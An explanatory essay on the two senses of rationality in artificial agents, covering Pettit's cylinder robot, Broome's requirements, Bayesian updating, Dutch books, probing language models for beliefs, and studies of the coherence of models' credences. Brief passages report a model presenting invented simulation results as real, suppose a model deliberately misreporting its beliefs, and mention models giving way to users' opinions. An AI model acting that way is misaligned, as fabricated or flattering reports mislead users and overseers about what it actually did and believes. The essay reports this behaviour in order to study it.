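# Belief-Based and Deliberative Rationality in Artificial Agents

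## Being rational and reasoning: the two forms distinguished

The word "rational" has two different meanings in philosophy and computer science. An agent has belief-based rationality if its beliefs fit the evidence, its beliefs and preferences fit one another, and its actions fit both, whatever produces the fit. An agent has deliberative rationality if it can reason step by step from considerations it has in view to an intention. Adult humans have both, and everyday talk rarely needs to separate them. The distinction matters more for artificial agents (programs or robots that take in information about their surroundings and act on it), because an engineer can build a machine whose beliefs and actions fit the evidence well but which never reasons.

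Researchers in artificial intelligence make a similar distinction. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed their field and found no agreed definition of a rational agent. They did find a useful distinction in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook between rational thinking, which follows the laws of logic, and rational behaviour, which aims at the best expected outcome. Correct inference is only one way to achieve that outcome.

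The philosopher Philip Pettit illustrated the difference in *Rationality, Reasoning and Group Agency* (2007) with the example of a small robot on a table top, among several cylinders. The robot scans the table. When it detects a cylinder lying on its side, it moves to it, sets it upright, and goes back to scanning.

Pettit counts this robot as an agent, and as rational in a small way, because it meets three standards. These apply to its attitudes, which are mental states directed at some content, such as believing that a cylinder has fallen or wanting it upright. The attitude-to-evidence standard requires the robot's representations to track what happens on the table. When a cylinder topples, the robot should come to represent it as lying down, and it should drop that representation when the cylinder is upright again. The attitude-to-attitude standard requires its attitudes to be consistent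 with one another. A robot that represented one cylinder as both upright and fallen would breach it. The attitude-to-action standard requires the robot to act in line with its goals and representations. If its goal is upright cylinders and it represents a fallen one by the left edge, it should go there and lift the cylinder. The robot can fumble occasionally, as long as it meets the standards reliably in ordinary conditions.

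On Pettit's view, the robot cannot reason. Its design keeps its attitudes rational, and the robot itself does nothing to keep them so. It can register that a cylinder has fallen, but it cannot ask whether this is true or consistent with something else it has registered, because it cannot think about the propositions it believes. A person who notices that two of her beliefs conflict can work out which to give up. If the robot's sensors deliver conflicting readings, the conflict is resolved only if the design already provides for it.

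Pettit still draws the distinction this way. In a 2025 interview on Sean Carroll's podcast, Mindscape, he contrasted thinking with what happens in a dog as it runs about. The dog's beliefs update all the time, but "more or less autonomically or subpersonally", through processes that happen in the dog rather than anything the dog does. Thinking, in his sense, is an intentional effort to form a belief, such as trying to recall whose face one saw yesterday or squinting at an animal in the distance. He calls his claim about animals a hunch, or a little more than one, but the distinction would hold even if some apes turned out to think in this sense.

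Pettit and Christian List later used the robot as a standard example for a general definition of agency that is easy to meet: an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how it requires things to be, and the capacity to intervene when the two differ. *Beyond Personhood* (2024), a paper on the limits of treating AI systems as persons in ethics, points out that many AI systems readily meet this definition. One of its examples closely resembles Pettit's robot: an arm controlled by a vision-language model (a neural network that handles images as well as text) with the task "move the bowl to the sink". The network and the camera image represent the scene, the task specifies the goal, and the arm moves the bowl.

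Some authors require more for agency in a serious sense. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report on whether AI systems might matter morally, notes that a definition that covers any entity that learns and pursues goals also covers a program that plays tic-tac-toe. It distinguishes intentional agency, which involves beliefs, desires and intentions, from reflective agency, which adds the ability to reflect on those states and endorse or reject them. Pettit's robot has at most intentional agency.

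### Coherence as a state, reasoning as an activity

John Broome draws a similar distinction for human beings. In *Practical Reasoning and Inference* (2013), he writes that rationality has to do with "good order among your mental attitudes". It makes requirements of people, just as the law requires them to pay taxes and convention requires them to shake hands with the right hand. Broome's *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006) lists some of these requirements: not to have contradictory beliefs, not to intend what one believes to be impossible, and to believe what obviously follows from something one already believes. Each applies to attitudes that a person holds together, and at any given moment the person either meets it or breaches it.

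Broome has worked out the instrumental requirement of rationality in detail. Suppose a person intends an end and believes that, without a certain means, the end would not come about for that reason. She also believes that the means will not happen unless she intends it. Rationality then requires her to intend the means. In Broome's example, someone intends to go to a conference and learns that she has to register in advance. Until she intends to register, her attitudes do not meet this requirement.

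The requirement doesn't specify how she makes her attitudes coherent again. She may work it out: I am going, I can't go without registering, so I'll register. She may simply wake up the next morning with the intention to register, without having thought about it. Or she may lose interest in the conference, so that she no longer violates the requirement. Her attitudes end up coherent in all three cases, but she reasons only in the first. For Broome, reasoning is a process in which some of a person's attitudes cause her to acquire a new one. He adds that reasoning must meet further conditions, because many other kinds of process can also cause a new belief.

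So one could in principle judge whether a mind is rational in Broome's sense from its state at a single moment, whereas reasoning takes time. Broome's *Précis* (2015) of the book *Rationality Through Reasoning* describes correct reasoning as something people can do to improve their rationality. How dependably it works is unsettled. Broome (2015), in *Synchronic requirements and diachronic permissions*, calls it a puzzle how reasoning can systematically bring anyone to satisfy the requirements of rationality, since the rules of reasoning do not systematically correspond to those requirements.

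Pettit and Broome mean slightly different things by rationality. Pettit's attitude-to-evidence standard concerns how well an agent's attitudes fit what its sensors deliver. Broome's requirements concern how its beliefs and intentions fit together, and he argues at length against the common opinion that being rational consists in responding correctly to reasons. Suppose the robot's memory sticks, so that it goes on representing a cylinder as fallen whatever its camera picks up, and keeps trying to lift it. The robot fails Pettit's standard, but its belief, goal and action are consistent with one another, and it could satisfy every requirement in the previous paragraphs. Belief-based rationality, as the term is used here, includes both fit with the evidence and fit among the agent's beliefs and intentions.

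### One umbrella, several sources

A woman takes an umbrella to work on a grey morning. Several things might have led her to take it, and the example is useful for defining the basic terms.

She may have taken the umbrella because of what she believes and prefers. A belief represents how things are, and it comes in degrees. She might give rain a probability of 0.7, which philosophers call her credence. A preference ranks one option or outcome above another. She would rather carry an umbrella and stay dry than have her hands free and get wet. Together, the belief and the preference can cause her to take the umbrella even while she is on the phone about something else.

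Or she may have taken the umbrella out of a propensity, a standing tendency to act in a certain way in a certain situation. Perhaps she always picks it up when she passes the stand. The habit serves the goal of staying dry, but nothing in her needs to represent that goal when the habit operates.

Or she deliberated. She stopped at the door and thought that rain was forecast from four and she would be walking home at five, so she would be walking in the rain. She meant to arrive dry, so she decided to take the umbrella. The step to the belief that she will be walking in the rain is an inference, because she forms a new attitude on the basis of others from which it seems to follow. (Broome reserves "inference" for the logical relation among the propositions and calls the mental process "reasoning".) The whole train of thought is deliberation, which is reasoning about what to do that ends in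 an intention. An intention is a settled commitment to do something, and it guides her later plans, such as which bag to bring.

Intentions differ from beliefs in what should happen when they do not match the world. Someone who believes it is raining but finds the street dry should give up the belief, whereas someone who intends to take an umbrella but finds it still in the stand should pick it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* compares intentions to an architect's blueprints, and beliefs to sketches of an existing building. The same article reports that some philosophers think deliberation goes only as far as a belief about what one ought to do, while others think it can extend to the action itself. Broome takes the middle position, that deliberation ends in an intention.

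A neighbour watching the woman sees the same thing in every version, though watching for longer helps somewhat. If she carries the umbrella through two weeks of clear skies, habit is the likely explanation. If she leaves it at home on clear days, belief and preference are more likely, although a more specific habit of taking the umbrella whenever the sky is dark would produce the same behaviour. Unreflective belief is even harder to distinguish from deliberation, because both respond to the forecast.

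Asking a person what she intends does not reliably reveal her intentions. Broome describes someone who shops every Friday, learns in July that the shops will close on the last Friday in August, and forms the intention to go on Thursday that week. By early August the shopper has temporarily forgotten this and, if asked which day they will shop that week, would answer "Friday". They still have the intention, though, and will go on Thursday because of it. People can be wrong about their own attitudes, and a machine's description of itself deserves no more trust than a person's.

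The difficulty arises for systems that produce language. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) notes that if humans produced the same outputs, we would take them to be acting intentionally, wanting to help and believing that their words give a helpful answer. He then asks whether the same is true of the machines.

In an influential reply, the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that anything we can usefully and extensively predict by treating it as having beliefs and desires is, by definition, an intentional system. On this view, there is no further question about whether it really has them. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, also emphasizes explanation but worries that Dennett's wording makes agency depend on the observer. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) makes a weaker claim, counting a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts its actions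 *as if* it had beliefs and goals.

A criterion of this kind suits belief-based rationality, since that form disregards what produces the fit, but it makes a rich enough set of propensities hard to distinguish from belief. It does not suit deliberation, because two systems can be equally predictable as believers when only one of them went through any steps of reasoning. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi remark that their field mostly evaluates the results of reasoning rather than the reasoning itself, because behaviour is easier to build and observe. That approach is sensible if one wants only good results.

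### The machines

Four kinds of machine matter for what follows.

In a programmed planning agent, the programmers write in the attitudes. The best-known design has separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions, and it allows desires to conflict. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018), a paper that uses human institutions as models for large AI systems, gives the example of an agent that desires both to eat chocolate and to lose weight. The agent then selects a desire to act on, which becomes its intention. The paper treats this selection as the deliberative part of agency. The approach belongs to what List describes as symbolic AI, which processes symbols explicitly with tools from logic and dominated the field in the second half of the twentieth century.

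In reinforcement learning, an agent starts with no such stores. It tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and an algorithm adjusts it to make actions that led to higher reward more likely. The result is a policy, which is a rule or trained network that maps situations to actions. The tic-tac-toe player is a minimal example. Like a propensity, a policy need not represent the goal it serves, although some trained agents may come to represent one.

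A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions. Developers don't write beliefs into it, but they can surround it with software that records its observations and plans as sentences and feeds them back to it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that such "language agents" have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of philosophical theories, including the theory that thought takes place in an inner language, which for these agents is English. It concedes that some theorists may disagree because they think a mental state must have the same internal workings that psychology finds in humans.

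A reasoning model is a language model with further training, much of it by reward, to write out intermediate steps before it answers or acts. This written reasoning, or chain of thought, looks more like deliberation than anything in the other machines. The resemblance is weak evidence of deliberation, since a network that learned from human text would produce human-looking reasons whether or not they affected its answer or action.

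### Implementing and testing

Implementing a form of rationality means building a mechanism that produces it, and a test for it is an observation that would come out differently if that mechanism were missing.

Suppose a second robot, which has no camera, works at a table like the one used by Pettit's robot. It sweeps the surface in a fixed pattern and raises whatever its arms bump into. After ten minutes the cylinders on both tables are standing, so counting upright cylinders does not distinguish the robots. If a cylinder then falls in a corner that each robot has just passed, Pettit's robot turns round and goes to it, while the second robot reaches it only when its pattern next leads there. This difference is evidence that Pettit's robot has a state that tracks where the cylinders are, which is the mechanism behind the attitude-to-evidence standard.

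A test for deliberation has to examine the steps of reasoning. Suppose someone tells the woman at the door, halfway through her thinking, that she has read the forecast for the wrong day. If her reasoning was producing her intention, the intention should now be open to change. If she picks up the umbrella regardless, perhaps she had another reason that she did not mention, or perhaps the thinking only accompanied a habit. Finding out which would take more trials. Machines are better subjects for such trials than people, because an experimenter can return a program to the same starting state, alter one stored belief or delete one line of written reasoning, and run it again.

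## Beliefs: how a machine can hold and revise them

An experimenter who wants to alter one of a machine's beliefs has to know which of its internal states are beliefs. A state plays the role of a belief if it meets Pettit's three standards: it tracks the evidence, coheres with the agent's other states and guides the agent's actions. A thermometer's reading tracks the temperature, but there are no other states for it to cohere with, and it guides no actions. The representations of the cylinders in Pettit's robot are better candidates because they meet all three standards. Functionalists hold that a belief is simply any state that plays this role.

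A representation must guide action to count as a belief. Suppose the robot also saved every camera image to a file that none of its other parts used. The file would track events on the table more closely than the robot's representations do, but it would contain none of the robot's beliefs, because it would not affect anything the robot did.

### Whether belief requires language

The philosopher Donald Davidson set a much stricter standard, which Kibble summarizes in *Communication Breakdown?*, a comparison of ideas of rationality in philosophy and AI. Davidson argued that to hold even one belief, an agent needs a substantial body of other beliefs and concepts and must be able to draw logical inferences with them. Only an agent that uses language can show evidence of all this, so he concluded that only language users can count as rational. He also considered autonomous drones, and held that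 a drone attacks a target because its designers and operators want the target attacked, while the drone itself has no such desire.

A defender of the robot can challenge the argument's demand for a large body of beliefs. The robot's few states are connected to one another, and it might have a much poorer belief than a person would, roughly that there is something over there to raise, even though it surely lacks the human concept of a cylinder, with everything people know about solids and shapes. The defender can also challenge the claim about evidence. Speech is good evidence of what a person believes because nobody can open the person up and look, but an engineer can open up the robot, find the state that changes when a cylinder falls, block it, and see whether the robot still goes to the right corner.

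The drone example shows where a machine's states came from, but not what role they play now. Kibble notes that Davidson declined to say whether the origin of these states is the only thing that prevents computers from being rational. List adds that humans are also made of individually mindless parts, so being made of mechanical parts cannot by itself rule out agency.

Language models raise the opposite doubt. They can produce any amount of language, but they may not have any internal state that tracks evidence and guides what they do.

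### Credences, Bayes' rule and the Dutch book

Beliefs that come in degrees, called credences, are coherent exactly when they obey the axioms of probability. No credence is below 0, and a claim that is certain to be true has credence 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences. The credences in a claim and its denial therefore add up to 1, and no claim can have a higher credence than a claim it entails. For example, a coherent agent cannot be more confident that it will rain all day than that it will rain at noon.

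These axioms apply to credences held at the same time. Bayes' rule states how a credence in a hypothesis H should change when evidence E comes in:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

Suppose the robot's camera has become unreliable. Before looking, the robot assigns a prior probability of 0.2 to a cylinder having fallen. The camera signals a fall with probability 0.9 if the cylinder is down and 0.3 if it is upright. The camera now signals a fall. The top line of the formula is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the bottom line is 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42. The new credence, or posterior, is 0.18 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.43. In a hundred such situations, the cylinder would be down 20 times, causing 18 signals, and upright 80 times, causing 24 false ones. So 18 of the 42 signals would be correct.

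The same calculation is easier in odds. The prior odds are 1 to 4. The signal is three times as likely if the cylinder is down, so the odds become 3 to 4. A second signal makes them 9 to 4, a probability of about 0.69, if its errors are independent of the first one's.

The best-known argument that credences ought to obey the axioms of probability is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.5 that it will not. The argument assumes that she regards her credence in a claim as the fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. She therefore pays 0.60 for a ticket on rain and 0.50 for a ticket on no rain, or 1.10 in total. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses 0.10 whatever the weather. De Finetti proved that a bettor can construct such a set of bets against a person if and only if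 her credences violate the axioms.

So her credences are defective as a set, and she could discover this without checking the weather. The argument does not prove that she will lose money, since she may refuse to bet or notice that the two bets together guarantee a loss. It also does not determine which credence she should change, since 0.6 and 0.4 would be coherent, and so would 0.5 and 0.5.

Coherent credences can also be very wrong. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent. This simple Dutch book also concerns only credences held at the same time, so it does not establish Bayes' rule. Requirements on how beliefs change over time are more controversial. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, for example, accepts that people should plan to update by Bayes' rule but finds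 no good argument that failing to carry out the plan is irrational.

### Three ways to build beliefs into a machine

Programmers can store an agent's beliefs as a list of sentences. The robot's list might contain "cylinder 3 is down" and "cylinder 4 is up", and the program would use the list to choose actions. An engineer can read these beliefs directly, delete one and see what changes. But a sentence is either on the list or not, so the robot has no degrees of belief, and "cylinder 3 is up" could be added even though it contradicts a sentence already there. The programmers have to add a procedure that detects the contradiction and removes something, and logicians have developed theories of what to remove. Kibble doubts that these stored data structures meet Davidson's conditions for belief, because it isn't clear that the agents have any concepts to go with them.

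An explicit probability distribution avoids both problems. The robot keeps a table with one row for every possible arrangement of the cylinders and a probability in each row. To find its credence that cylinder 3 is down, it adds the probabilities in the rows where cylinder 3 is down. After each camera reading, it applies Bayes' rule to every row. As long as the probabilities add up to 1, its credences are coherent.

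This method becomes harder to use as the number of possibilities grows. Three cylinders have 8 arrangements of up and down, and twenty have more than a million. The programmers must also supply the possibilities and their likelihoods in advance. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, point out that Bayes' rule is simple to write down but often has no exact solution in practice, because the likelihoods depend on hidden quantities that can take infinitely many values. A program then has to estimate the answer, for instance by running many random simulations.

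*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a network as simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight that training adjusts over millions or billions of examples. Given the words "New Orleans is in", a good language model gives a high probability to "Louisiana". No single weight contains this fact, and the trained network has no list or table of facts. The model turns each word into a long row of numbers, called activations, and changes these numbers layer by layer as information moves from earlier words to later ones. The last row determines the probabilities of the next word.

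Information can enter such a network through training or through the prompt. Training changes the weights, and the change lasts. A sentence in the prompt changes only the activations, and its effect normally ends with the conversation. The design does not ensure in either case that the model's answers to separate questions are consistent with each other, as answers from a table must be.

Some critics infer from a language model's training that it only predicts words and therefore believes nothing. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy, because the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Natural selection shaped humans to leave descendants, yet humans form true beliefs, partly because true beliefs help them do so. Representing what is true could likewise help a network predict text. This argument shows only that models could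 have beliefs, and finding out whether they do requires examining the models themselves.

### Criteria for belief in a language model

Economists measure a person's credences by offering her bets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this will not work for language models, because nobody can pay a model and it is unclear whether it would care about money. But researchers have complete access to a model's activations and can change them. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning a feature that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that helps determine the output.

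The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that receives the model's activations but not the sentence that produced them. Researchers run many true and false statements through the model, record the activations at some layer, and train the probe to tell which statements are true. Then they test it on new statements. The method is rather like learning to tell from a brain scan whether someone believes what she is hearing. In the simplest case, the probe finds a direction in the space of activations with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other.

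Herrmann and Levinstein set four criteria for such a representation to count as a belief, and each comes in degrees.

**Accuracy** requires the representation to be mostly right about matters the model ought to have true beliefs about, such as well-known facts. This is stricter than requiring it to fit the evidence, since a model trained on lies could reasonably believe falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein choose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would help to explain a model's success. But accuracy on a list of facts can mislead. In earlier work they re-examined probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on affirmative sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once the test included negated sentences, where guessing would score about 50.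 The probes had evidently picked up a property that correlated with truth only in the training sentences.

**Coherence** requires the representation to be consistent with logic or probability and to stay the same when a statement is rephrased. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses a related idea, treating a belief as structured when the model also answers questions about neighbouring facts correctly. Coherence isn't sufficient either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as a representation of what is true.

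**Uniformity** requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. The evidence is mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the truth direction could differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that not all language models have a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models represent truth more strongly, especially under negation. A model without a consistent direction could still track truth separately in each subject, and Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include this criterion largely because a uniform representation is useful to researchers.

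**Use** requires the representation to guide the output. An accurate probe does not show this, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use, like the robot's file of camera images. To test for use, researchers have to alter the representation and see how the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a prompt about someone who is leaving the house in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The experimenter finds the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and shifts them towards representing that claim as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation as a belief.

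Researchers have clear results of this kind for grammar, where erasing information about singular and plural makes a model worse at matching verbs to subjects. Such results are harder to get for belief, because how a model acts on a belief also depends on its goals. A model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would both benefit from true beliefs but would behave differently. Probing methods are also disputed. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that existing methods often rely on flawed assumptions.

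### Whether models' credences are coherent

Most tests of coherence examine the probabilities a model states rather than its activations. *BASIL* (2025), which studies how models give way to users' opinions, defines a model's beliefs as these stated probabilities, without assuming that they match anything inside the model. An early study of this kind, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models often broke the rules of probability, and in ways that resembled human errors.

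Andrews and Sarkar use the Dutch book to measure how incoherent a model's stated probabilities are. They treat the probabilities as prices and compute the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. For the woman with credences of 0.6 and 0.5, that profit is 0.05, which is also how far each of her credences is from the nearest coherent pair, 0.55 and 0.45. The test doesn't require knowing what actually happens, so it works even for events in the distant future.

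Andrews and Sarkar showed fifteen models the last sixty daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They formed 14 events from four basic ranges and asked about each in a fresh session. In one especially incoherent case, a model gave two adjoining ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which sum to 0.7833, but gave the two combined a probability of 0.8167.

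Averaged over 100 combinations of stock and day, the guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' forecasts were similarly accurate despite this hundredfold difference. Still, more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Questions that linked two stocks or several days made incoherence worse.

Filbry and colleagues used forecasting questions to look for Dutch books in 30 scenarios with each of three models. When they asked related questions in separate chats, they found a violation in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and axiom. The rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one of the 30 scenarios for Gemma 4 31B when they asked the same questions in one chat.

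### Whether they update correctly

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) took credences from the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text, rather than asking the model for numbers. In one example, the model reads a conversation about literature followed by "My favourite author is", and the researchers compare the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen". They then insert evidence that the speaker prefers reading social observers, and compare the two again. They also measure how probable the evidence is after each name, which determines how far the odds should move under Bayes' theorem.

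They repeated this for 6,460 combinations of names, evidence and conversation in models from five families. Actual and correct changes were positively correlated in every model, and the correlation rose with model size, from 0.48 in the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.74 in a version of Qwen 2.5 with nearly 15 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). But every model updated too little. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the logarithm of the odds changed on average by 0.46 times the correct amount. If the robot updated like that, the camera's signal would raise its credence from 0.2 to 0.29 instead of 0.43.

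These were base models, trained only to predict text, and all are small by current standards. Imran and colleagues also leave open whether the probability of a phrase is a good measure of the beliefs that guide a model's actions.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) also reads probabilities from inside the model, for the possible answers to multiple-choice questions. The model answers the same question repeatedly, seeing its earlier answers each time. A coherent agent should not be able to predict which way its credence will drift, because if it expected to be more confident later, it should be more confident already. The paper found that the probabilities drifted at first, then settled into a coherent distribution after enough repetitions.

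Filbry and colleagues gave models a harder task with a known right answer. They invented worlds with eight fictional classes of protein and six possible experiments, and told the model every probability it needed. The model chose experiments and, after seeing each result, stated a new probability distribution over the eight classes. A program with an explicit distribution applied Bayes' rule to the same evidence. The distributions stated by five open models that answered without written reasoning soon diverged from the program's. These models ended with over 30 percentage points less probability on the correct class than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments.

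Three of the five models could also reason in writing, and with that switched on their answers were nearly exact, with only arithmetic slips remaining. In a version with no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation, could not run one, and reported invented results. When given a programming environment, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program. The models in this experiment can calculate what to believe, like a statistician with pencil and paper, which is different from having states that adjust to the evidence by themselves.

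Correct updating does not always give the best results. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tested several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, but others, which seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, often did better on the task itself. Chen and colleagues attribute this to errors in the models' own probabilities for the evidence. Suppose the robot believes its camera gives false signals 30 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 60 per cent. Bayes' rule gives 0.43 with the robot's figure and 0.27 with the true one. A robot that started with the wrong figure but updated too little, stopping at 0.29, would be closer to the right answer.

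### Whether stated credences guide decisions

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues turned Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use into a test that needs no access to activations. They gave language models descriptions of patients in four medical tasks, such as detecting structural heart disease. The model stated the probability that the patient had the condition and, in a separate session, decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

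If the stated probability sums up everything the model has gathered about the patient, then its decision should not further help predict whether the patient is ill. The decision did help in all 16 combinations of model and task, so the models had information that showed in their decisions but not in their stated beliefs. On average, adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the prediction error by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and by about 5 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. The decisions clearly shifted in a consistent direction with the stated probability in 9 of the 16 combinations, and clearly failed to in only one.

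So the stronger models' stated credences are close to the ones they act on, at least in these tasks. The test cannot rule out that a model deliberately misreports its beliefs and then acts in line with the false report. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were coherent with one another, and found that the models that made good decisions were not necessarily the most coherent.

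### When the answer changes with the prompt

The strongest reason to doubt that language models have beliefs is that irrelevant wording changes their answers. A person whose credence in rain depended on her phone battery would hardly seem to have an opinion about rain. Andrews and Sarkar tested such effects by adding a remark from the person requesting the forecast, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of these remarks made GPT-OSS-120B significantly more incoherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. Chance cannot explain much of its incoherence, since 95 per cent of its answers were identical across five repetitions of the same question.

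One reply distinguishes competence from performance. Millière and Buckner note that a system can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, and can also succeed by a shallow trick. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions into a single query, the model's incoherence almost disappeared. Filbry and colleagues found a similar result and conclude that models know the elementary rules of probability but have no lasting representation to apply them to across chats. This reply supports the claim that models understand probability better than it supports the claim that they have beliefs, because someone with no view about a stock could also give 14 consistent numbers if she saw all the questions at once.

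Another reply is that a model's beliefs are whatever stays the same when the wording changes. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) takes this approach by asking how probable it is that a model supports a statement across contexts. A model that says Paris is in France however the question is worded would believe it, while a forecast that changes with a remark about coffee would express a weak belief or none. People are no different in kind, since their judgements also vary with wording. On this view, whether a model has beliefs depends on the model and the subject. When Yamin and colleagues reworded their request for a probability, the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as when the same request was repeated, while those of Llama 4 Scout changed much more.

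A model may also lack a single set of beliefs that spans all its conversations. Without added memory, each conversation starts from the same weights and has no access to the others, so a credence formed in one cannot constrain a credence formed in the next. Filbry and colleagues recommend adding software that keeps an explicit record of the model's credences and carries it from one conversation to another. The network would propose hypotheses and judge the evidence, and the software would store the results. An experimenter could then change one credence in the record and see whether the agent's next decision changed too.

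## Preferences: how choices can be coherent, and whether language models' are

Changing an agent's credence in something changes its decision only if the agent cares about that thing. A woman who likes getting wet may become certain of rain and still leave her umbrella behind. Inferring beliefs from actions therefore also requires an account of preferences, including what makes them coherent.

### Four conditions on preferences

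Decision theorists usually start with a set of outcomes and add gambles over them, such as a coin toss that yields one outcome on heads and another on tails. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions, or axioms.

Completeness requires that, for any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Continuity requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it is indifferent between B and some gamble between A and C. Someone who would not accept any risk of death, however small, for a better dinner violates continuity. Independence requires that mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, with the same probability, does not change the agent's preference between them. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should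 prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many people do not think rationality requires completeness, because rationality governs the judgements an agent has without requiring the agent to have any. A student who cannot rank a career in music against one in medicine is not necessarily indifferent between them. An indifferent student would choose medicine if doctors' salaries rose slightly, but this student might still be undecided. Instead of completeness, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring that the gaps in an agent's preferences can be filled without breaking the other conditions.

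If an agent meets all four axioms, there is a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment, summarizes the result as "rational decision making is best-average-case decision making". The agent's preferences determine the utilities except for the choice of a zero and a unit, which is also what differs between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

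The theorem shows that the agent chooses *as if* it were maximising expected utility, but the agent need not calculate anything, since habit or good design could produce the same choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated the probabilities as objective chances, like those of a fair coin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, many later theorists use the agent's own degrees of belief instead, which better suits decisions that depend on the weather.

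For the woman with the umbrella, the best outcome is to stay dry with her hands free, and the worst is to get wet. Let these have utilities of 100 and 0. Staying dry but having to carry an umbrella lies in between. If she is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, then staying dry with the umbrella has a utility of 80.

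Her credence in rain is 0.7. If she takes the umbrella, she stays dry whatever happens, for a utility of 80. If she leaves it, her expected utility is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 30. So she takes it, and she would leave it only if her credence in rain fell below 0.2.

A neighbour who sees her take the umbrella cannot work out her credence or her utilities from that choice. She would take it if she were only 30 per cent confident of rain but hardly minded carrying it, and also if she were 95 per cent confident and hated carrying it.

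### The money pump

The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump argument, which resembles the Dutch book argument. Suppose the woman prefers a red umbrella to a green one, a blue one to the red one, and the green one to the blue one, and would pay 1 for each swap to an umbrella she prefers. She owns the green one. A trader offers to swap it for the red one, then the red one for the blue one, then the blue one for the green one, charging 1 each time. She accepts every offer and ends up 3 poorer with the umbrella she started with. The trader can then repeat the cycle.

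She can escape if she looks ahead. If she buys the blue umbrella, she will then pay to swap it for the green one. She prefers the red umbrella to the green one, so she buys the red one, refuses the blue one, and has paid 1 for something she wanted. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, accepts that this reasoning defeats the standard money pump, but he describes other series of offers in which it leads an agent with cyclical preferences into self-defeating behaviour. *Money-Pump Arguments*, which defends such arguments, also relies on versions that work against agents with foresight.

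However, incoherent preferences are not always exploitable. In *On money pumps* (2001), Cubitt and Sugden formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and showed that behaviour can be invulnerable without satisfying any of the standard consistency assumptions. An agent that refuses every trade is trivially safe, but their result also covers agents that meet a requirement they call maximal opportunism. They needed two more conditions to derive a single consistent ordering.

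An agent that nobody manages to exploit may still have incoherent preferences, so an experimenter has to look for incoherence by comparing the agent's choices directly. Exploitation is still a practical worry for anyone who lets a program trade on their behalf.

### A machine with its preferences written in

A programmer can guarantee coherence by giving a machine an explicit utility function and explicit credences, and having it compute the expected utility of each option. Standard planning programs work this way. They need a reward function and a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action (Rawat 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

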